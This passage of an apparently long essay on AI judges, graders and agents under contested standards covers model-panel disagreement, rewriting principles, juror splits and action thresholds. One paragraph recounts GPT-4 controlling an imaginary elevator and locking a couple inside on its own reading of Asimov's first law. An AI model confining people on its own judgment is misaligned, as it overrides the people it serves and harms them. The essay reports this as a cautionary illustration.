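The narrow and broad methods both reduced disagreement about assumptions and about humanity's benefit, but they can lead a model to opposite verdicts on the same response. The developer's choice of method could therefore affect which verdict the panel agrees on. With no instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, so leaving the method open isn't neutral.

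The second remedy was to rewrite the principles. For this experiment, the researchers replaced the panel with a single Qwen model, which judged each response once under each of 12 methods. They chose the five principles on which those verdicts varied most and had a smaller model propose new wording.

They tried two procedures. In the first, the smaller model saw three disputed conversations and wrote ten versions of the principle per round, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy. In the second, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave 80 per cent of the weight to agreement and 20 per cent to staying close to the original wording. Seven people then judged whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning. These are the best rewrites that a majority of them accepted:

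| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |
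| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The first procedure often changed the meaning, and a majority accepted only one of its five rewrites. It turned the principle about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". That wording may be easy to apply consistently, but it has little to do with those risks.

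Even the accepted rewrites may have increased agreement by making the principles easier to satisfy. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so judges could disagree about whether it meets the original principle, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. If nearly every response passes, entropy is close to zero, even if the principle handles the few difficult cases badly. Reporting the share of responses that passed before and after each rewrite would help show whether this happened.

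He and colleagues compared models only with other models. The seven people checked the wording of the principles but did not judge any conversations, so lower entropy does not show that the models' verdicts came closer to people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed on legal tasks much more than models did, even when the models came from different families. If every model gave the majority's verdict, the models would agree perfectly, but their verdicts would not reflect the minority's views.

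In the spill example, a developer could replace "take reasonable care" with "mop up every spill within ten minutes". The graders would then agree about almost every shop, but the hundred jurors would be as divided as before over whether ten minutes was reasonable. To find out whether a rewrite brings models closer to people, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same cases under the original standard, then compare their verdicts with the models' verdicts from before and after the rewrite.

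## Whether a model should match, narrow or report the spread

Training and prompting can push a model's verdicts on the spill towards a 60/40 split or towards 100/0, so a developer has to decide how the model should handle the jurors' disagreement. She could have the model answer in the same proportions as the jurors, give every customer the same answer, or state the proportions and leave the decision to a person. She could also treat the proportions as evidence about a moral question that counting verdicts can't settle. The best choice depends largely on whether the model is deciding disputes, giving advice, grading other models or choosing its own conduct.

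### Answering in the same proportions

The case for matching is that it gives the minority's view some influence on results. Suppose 60 per cent of jurors would find for a customer who slipped in a shop, and 40 per cent would find for the shop. If 1,000 customers slip in identical circumstances and each asks the model to decide her claim, a model that samples its verdicts from the jurors' split finds for about 600 customers and against about 400. The totals would be much the same if one randomly chosen juror decided each claim. A model that always takes the majority's view finds for all 1,000 customers, so the minority's view has no effect on the results.

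Matching does not make the model agree with people more often, though. If a share p of jurors find negligence, a sampled verdict agrees with that of a randomly chosen juror with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For the spill this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 per cent, while the majority's verdict agrees with 60 per cent of jurors.

| Jurors' split | Sampled verdict agrees with a random juror | Majority verdict agrees with a random juror |
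|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% |
| 75/25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% |

Sampling never does better on this measure. Its advantage lies only in getting the totals right over many cases.

The same formula gives the chance that two sampled verdicts on one case agree. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to check the consistency of a model trained to flatter users less, with ten answers to each of 250 prompts. The researchers considered arbitrary judgment "extremely undesirable" but worried that a model judging at random might score surprisingly well on their main tests.

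A supporter of sampling might appeal to a philosophical argument for lotteries. John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it, and that slightly unequal claims call for slightly unequal chances. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) develops weighted lotteries for cases where there is too little of a good to satisfy every claim. The customer and the shop can't both win, so a supporter of sampling might give the customer a 60 per cent chance of winning and the shop 40.

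But the jurors' split doesn't measure the strength of the two claims. The forty jurors who excuse the shop may think the customer's case hopeless, or nearly as good as the shop's. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) also points out that Broome gives little argument for weighted lotteries, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Damages can be divided anyway. Paying every customer 60 per cent of her loss would cost shops as much as paying 600 customers in full, and no one's compensation would depend on luck, although no customer would recover her full loss.

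Courts disapprove of judges deciding by chance. In Virginia, Judge James Shull twice tossed a coin in open court to decide which parent would have their child for the preferred part of a holiday. He said in his defense that he wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves, and that neither had objected (Keenan, 2007, *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. Shull*). The state's Supreme Court removed him from office for the coin tosses and for misconduct in another hearing. It wrote that tossing a coin "suggests that courts do not decide cases on their merits" (quoted in Bdaily, 2007, *Judge sacked after coin toss verdict*).

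Yet courts do accept chance in the choice of judge. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) explains that Brazilian law generally requires courts to assign cases at random so that nobody can pick the judge in advance. Where judges differ as much as Miami's asylum judges did, random assignment may affect the outcome as much as a coin toss would. But the assigned judge must still weigh the evidence and give reasons that the loser can appeal. A model that samples its verdict can also write reasons, but on another run it might write equally sound ones for the opposite result, as models did on the questions from divided appeals.

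### Judge Newsom's thirty definitions

Judge Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, has defended variation in models' answers on other grounds. In *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024), a man had robbed a shop cashier at gunpoint in about a minute, apparently without touching him. The sentencing guidelines add to the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court held that its precedents required the increase. Newsom agreed that they did but thought the precedents were wrong. In a separate opinion, he described asking language models what the phrase ordinarily means.

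Newsom asked Claude the question twice and was alarmed to get slightly different answers. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The answers varied in length and examples, but all centered on tangible force, through either bodily contact or some object. He came to see the variation as a virtue. He reasoned that if someone could ask every speaker of American English, their answers would also differ at the margins around a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning.

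Random sampling gives this comparison little support. A developer can change how much a model's answers vary by adjusting its temperature, without any change in how people speak. Thirty answers from three models also can't replace answers from thirty people. *Prompting from the bench* examines whether models' judgments of ordinary meaning are stable and whether they are close to those of lay readers. Newsom's experiment is relevant to stability, but only a survey of people could show whether the models' spread resembles theirs.

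The answers also varied in the wrong way, differing in style but agreeing in substance, whereas the jurors who judged the spill disagreed about the verdict. Newsom acknowledges that he asked for a definition, while other researchers had asked models to apply a term to the facts of a case. The dispute in *Deleon* was over application. By Judge Robin Rosenbaum's count, five federal appeals courts, including hers and Newsom's, applied the phrase to robbers who controlled their victims with a gun alone, while at least three others required something more. The thirty similar definitions did not reveal that split. Judges also rely on precedent and official commentary, so their disagreement doesn't prove that ordinary speakers are divided, but it does show that agreement on a definition can coexist with disagreement about a case.

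Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, question whether such queries have one correct answer. In an earlier case, Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The word has several plausible readings, and a judge would normally compare them and publicly defend a choice. The model's tidy reply could make the choice of reading look like a fact about language.

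Newsom read all thirty answers together and looked for what they shared, which is closer to taking the majority's view than to acting on one random answer. His concurrence therefore doesn't support a model that rejects 400 of 1,000 identical claims.

### Giving everyone the same answer

The best reason for a single answer is equal treatment. The 400 customers who lose under sampling are no different from the 600 who win. A single answer also lets a shop manager plan, because she knows in advance how quickly her staff must reach a spill.

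He and colleagues also argue that courts can tolerate vague standards because appeals, precedent and doctrines against vague statutes limit what one judge can do with them. A model that applies a written principle usually works without such checks. In their example, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple inside to keep them safe. Later, though the law's text had not changed, it let them out, reasoning that confinement might now do more harm than good.

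Gur-Arieh and colleagues oppose this remedy. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the argument among people that would normally come first. They think disagreement in He's panel of models reflects reasonable moral differences, and that agreement might be more troubling because it would suggest a consensus that does not exist. People and institutions also settle on one reading, but a model does so for many more users, who often treat its reply as final and have no recognized way to appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often must pick one reading to be useful.

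Much of this objection is to concealment, which a developer can avoid. A model could find for every customer and tell each one that about 40 per cent of jurors would disagree. But it would still apply one reading to everybody, and the disclosure would not help a shop that loses every case.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of one kind "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that monoculture is unfair even when overall accuracy is high, because the people the algorithm misjudges are shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms employers use. They concede that this reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed bar.

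Negligence claims are more like the fixed bar, since one customer's win doesn't reduce the number of others who can win. Suppose only 40 per cent of jurors would find a shop negligent over a different kind of accident. A thousand independent jurors deciding one claim each would compensate about 400 customers, while a model that follows the majority would compensate none. The effect would be harshest on anyone who faces the model repeatedly, such as a shop with an unusual but defensible cleaning routine.

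A shared algorithm can also reduce accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own. Separate algorithms can make independent errors, so together they can bring more information to the decisions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system combining all the separate algorithms could do at least as well, though they doubt that anyone could build it in practice. For the spill, a survey that pools a hundred jurors' verdicts comes close to such a system. A panel of current models may add much less information, because their answers are often alike.

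These results assume that some candidates are better than others. If the law leaves the spill case open, as Hart thought standards sometimes do, there may be no correct verdict for independent judges to converge on. The danger of a shared model would then be that one company settles an open question for everyone, rather than that it gets the answer wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that, in practice, using a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect, because every result traces back to it, but gives people one target to game. For example, a shop that knew the model rated every nine-minute delay as reasonable could tell its staff to wait nine minutes before mopping.

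*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) considers deliberate variation desirable where arbitrary individual decisions are less worrying than uniform ones. For compensation claims, though, rejecting 400 identical claims at random seems worse than applying one contestable standard, as long as losers can appeal to a person. A regulator who wanted variety could let different tribunals adopt different models. Similar customers would sometimes get different results, as they already do before different judges, but each tribunal could state and defend its standard.

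### Stating the proportions

A model that reports the split lets a person consider the disagreement when making the decision. American courts already use expected disagreement in a somewhat similar way, to determine whether a judge or a jury decides.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873) concerned a six-year-old boy whose foot caught in an unlocked railway turntable while he was playing. The railway argued that the judge should have decided whether it had been careless, because nobody disputed the facts. The Court held that even when the facts are undisputed, the question belongs to the jury if one sensible, impartial person would infer proper care and another equally sensible person would not. Judges may decide extreme cases, as when a coach driver deliberately drives within inches of a precipice. The Court thought the evidence against the railway "not strong" but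 let the $7,500 verdict stand. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the Court restated the test, leaving negligence to the jury whenever reasonable people may fairly differ about it.

A developer could copy this arrangement by having the model answer alone when nearly everyone would agree and pass contested cases to a person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. But a model's inconsistency seems a poor guide to how evenly people would split, so survey data would be a better trigger where it exists.

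Judges who apply the *Stout* test don't survey anyone either. They imagine the spread and can get it wrong. The justices in *Scott v. Harris*, the police chase case, could have learned from a survey that about a quarter of the public would not accept the ramming as justified, but not whether those dissenters were reasonable.

Trademark law comes closer to counting, because courts often ask whether an appreciable number of ordinarily careful buyers are likely to confuse two brands. In theory no percentage decides the matter, but Written Description (2019), a blog about intellectual property, reports a speaker's claim that in practice the threshold is around 15 per cent. A brand owner can therefore win even if most buyers would not confuse the two brands.

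A minority can be enough here because the survey counts people who have made a mistake and may suffer from it, not opinions on whether the rival company behaved reasonably. Even so, someone must decide how much confusion is too much, since banning the rival's name may also harm buyers who were never confused. In a negligence case, a judge could learn very little about who should win from a 15 per cent share that would decide a trademark case.

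The main objection to reporting the spread is that whoever receives the number may defer to it. Models' estimates of public opinion are often wrong, and a wrong percentage looks as precise as a right one. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can get the overall percentage exactly right and still swap two groups' views. A judge who asked such a model how older customers view the spill would be badly misled.

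### Treating the proportions as evidence

A developer may doubt that even an accurate survey can settle what care the shop owed. Rane observes that the average person may sometimes text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. In the tugboat case, Judge Hand said that common prudence usually is reasonable prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure". On this view, the model should reason about the risk to customers and the burden on staff, and give some weight to the jurors' split.

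How much weight it deserves depends on facts that the count does not contain. Suppose there is a right answer about the spill, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each juror independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. After a 60 to 40 vote, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.6/0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5²⁰,

or about 3,300 to 1. If each juror had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because hindsight misled them all, the odds would be 3,300 to 1 that the majority was wrong. The votes are identical in the two cases.

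Independence matters just as much. Suppose the hundred jurors belong to five groups of 20 whose members always think alike. Three groups blame the shop and two excuse it. The lead of 20 votes then counts as a lead of only one, and the odds fall from 3,300:1 to 1.5:1.

Arbel proposes a modest use of this kind for courts. A judge could consult estimates of lay judgment as she would a dictionary, and would be free to reject them. One of his examples is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, in which a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a television commercial offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points as a real offer. Survey evidence would not have bound her, but if she had ruled against it, readers would have seen that she was making a choice and could have asked her to justify it. This use is compatible with Miller and Perry's argument that facts about a community can't define reasonableness,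 because the survey informs the ruling without defining the standard.

But a model that goes beyond counting jurors' views needs another source of values. If it overrules 60 per cent of jurors because of a principle it learned in training, the developer has in effect decided what care shops owe their customers. A judge who does the same signs an opinion that a higher court can reverse. Treating the split as evidence is therefore safer when an accountable person weighs it.

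### Judges, advisers and graders

A model that adjudicates claims has to reach a result, and a customer who loses deserves a reason that would apply equally to the next customer, which favors one consistent answer. The majority's verdict is a sensible default when the law doesn't settle a case, but not when the majority has misread the law, as many of the federal judges did in the car accident case. There is a stronger reason to give the case to a human judge when the split is closer.

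An adviser doesn't have to reach a verdict. Someone deciding whether to sue a shop over a fall mainly needs to know how other people are likely to see the case and why they might disagree. Saying confidently that the shop was negligent would leave out the risk of losing. Giving a verdict sampled from the spread would be worse, because one unlucky draw might lead the person to abandon a good claim. The adviser should report what proportion of people would judge the case each way, whose judgments these are and how uncertain the estimate is.

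Graders need to be consistent because developers train on their verdicts, but they don't have to answer yes or no. A grader can record 0.6 every time it sees the spill, instead of answering yes on six runs out of ten or on all ten. The developer then knows the case was close and can decide separately what to train the model to do. This would also answer much of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' complaint about false consensus. But the 0.6 should come from human judgments. Three yes votes from a panel of five models would give the same figure, but it wouldn't measure disagreement among jurors.

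### Thresholds for agents

An agent that runs the shop's cleaning schedule needs a rule for turning the percentage into a decision. A developer might let it act only if at least 90 per cent of jurors would accept its plan.

The right threshold depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of an act if it is acceptable and H the harm if it is not, and treat the share of jurors who accept it, p, as the probability that it is acceptable. Acting is then worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

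p > H/(H + B).

A threshold of 0.9 suits acts for which H is nine times B. This threshold is too cautious for putting out a warning cone and too permissive for using a cleaning chemical that might blind someone. Treating the share of jurors as a probability is only a shortcut, but the formula still shows why one threshold can't suit every act.

Sometimes too few jurors will accept any of the available acts. Suppose 40 per cent would accept leaving the spill for ten minutes, and 70 per cent would accept leaving the till unattended to mop it at once. The agent has to do one or the other, and jurors can condemn waiting too. It needs a fallback, such as asking the manager or, if she doesn't reply in time, choosing the option that more jurors accept.

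Errors in the estimate also lead an agent to carry out acts that too few people would accept. If 85 per cent of the public would accept an act, a random sample of 100 people will still produce at least 90 acceptances about one time in ten. An agent that checked 20 such acts with separate samples would carry out about two that passed by luck. The danger is greater if the agent relies on a model's forecast, since GPT-4's estimates of opinion were off by about 20 points on average. A cautious developer would require the lower end of the margin of error to meet the threshold.

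A high overall acceptance rate can hide objections from everyone the act burdens. Suppose the agent parks a cleaning machine on the shop's only wheelchair ramp for an hour. If the 8 per cent of customers who need the ramp all object and everyone else accepts it, the act passes with 92 per cent acceptance. The developer could require 90 per cent acceptance within each affected group, but she would then need enough people from every group to measure it.

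*PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated agents that must sometimes decide whether to break a rule, sets a minimum legitimacy score. An agent whose score is too low must follow the rule, whatever the benefit of breaking it. Otherwise, it weighs risk, benefit and other factors before deciding. Juror acceptance could work the same way. If too few jurors accepted an act, the agent would not do it, but wide acceptance would not be enough to justify it. An agent could then refuse to text while driving even if 90 per cent of people would excuse it.

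*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard that relies on confirmation instead of a percentage. Under this standard, an agent must describe any high-risk act and get approval before carrying it out. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect other people, or have significant financial or legal consequences. A court could check whether the developer had built in the approval step, which is easier than judging whether an AI's output was reasonable.

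Requiring approval protects the person who gives it better than it protects anyone else. A manager can approve a ten-minute delay that puts customers at risk, and a customer who slips has no say in that decision. An estimate of how jurors would judge the delay would be most useful on the screen where the manager approves it, especially if it shows how customers who fear a fall would judge it.
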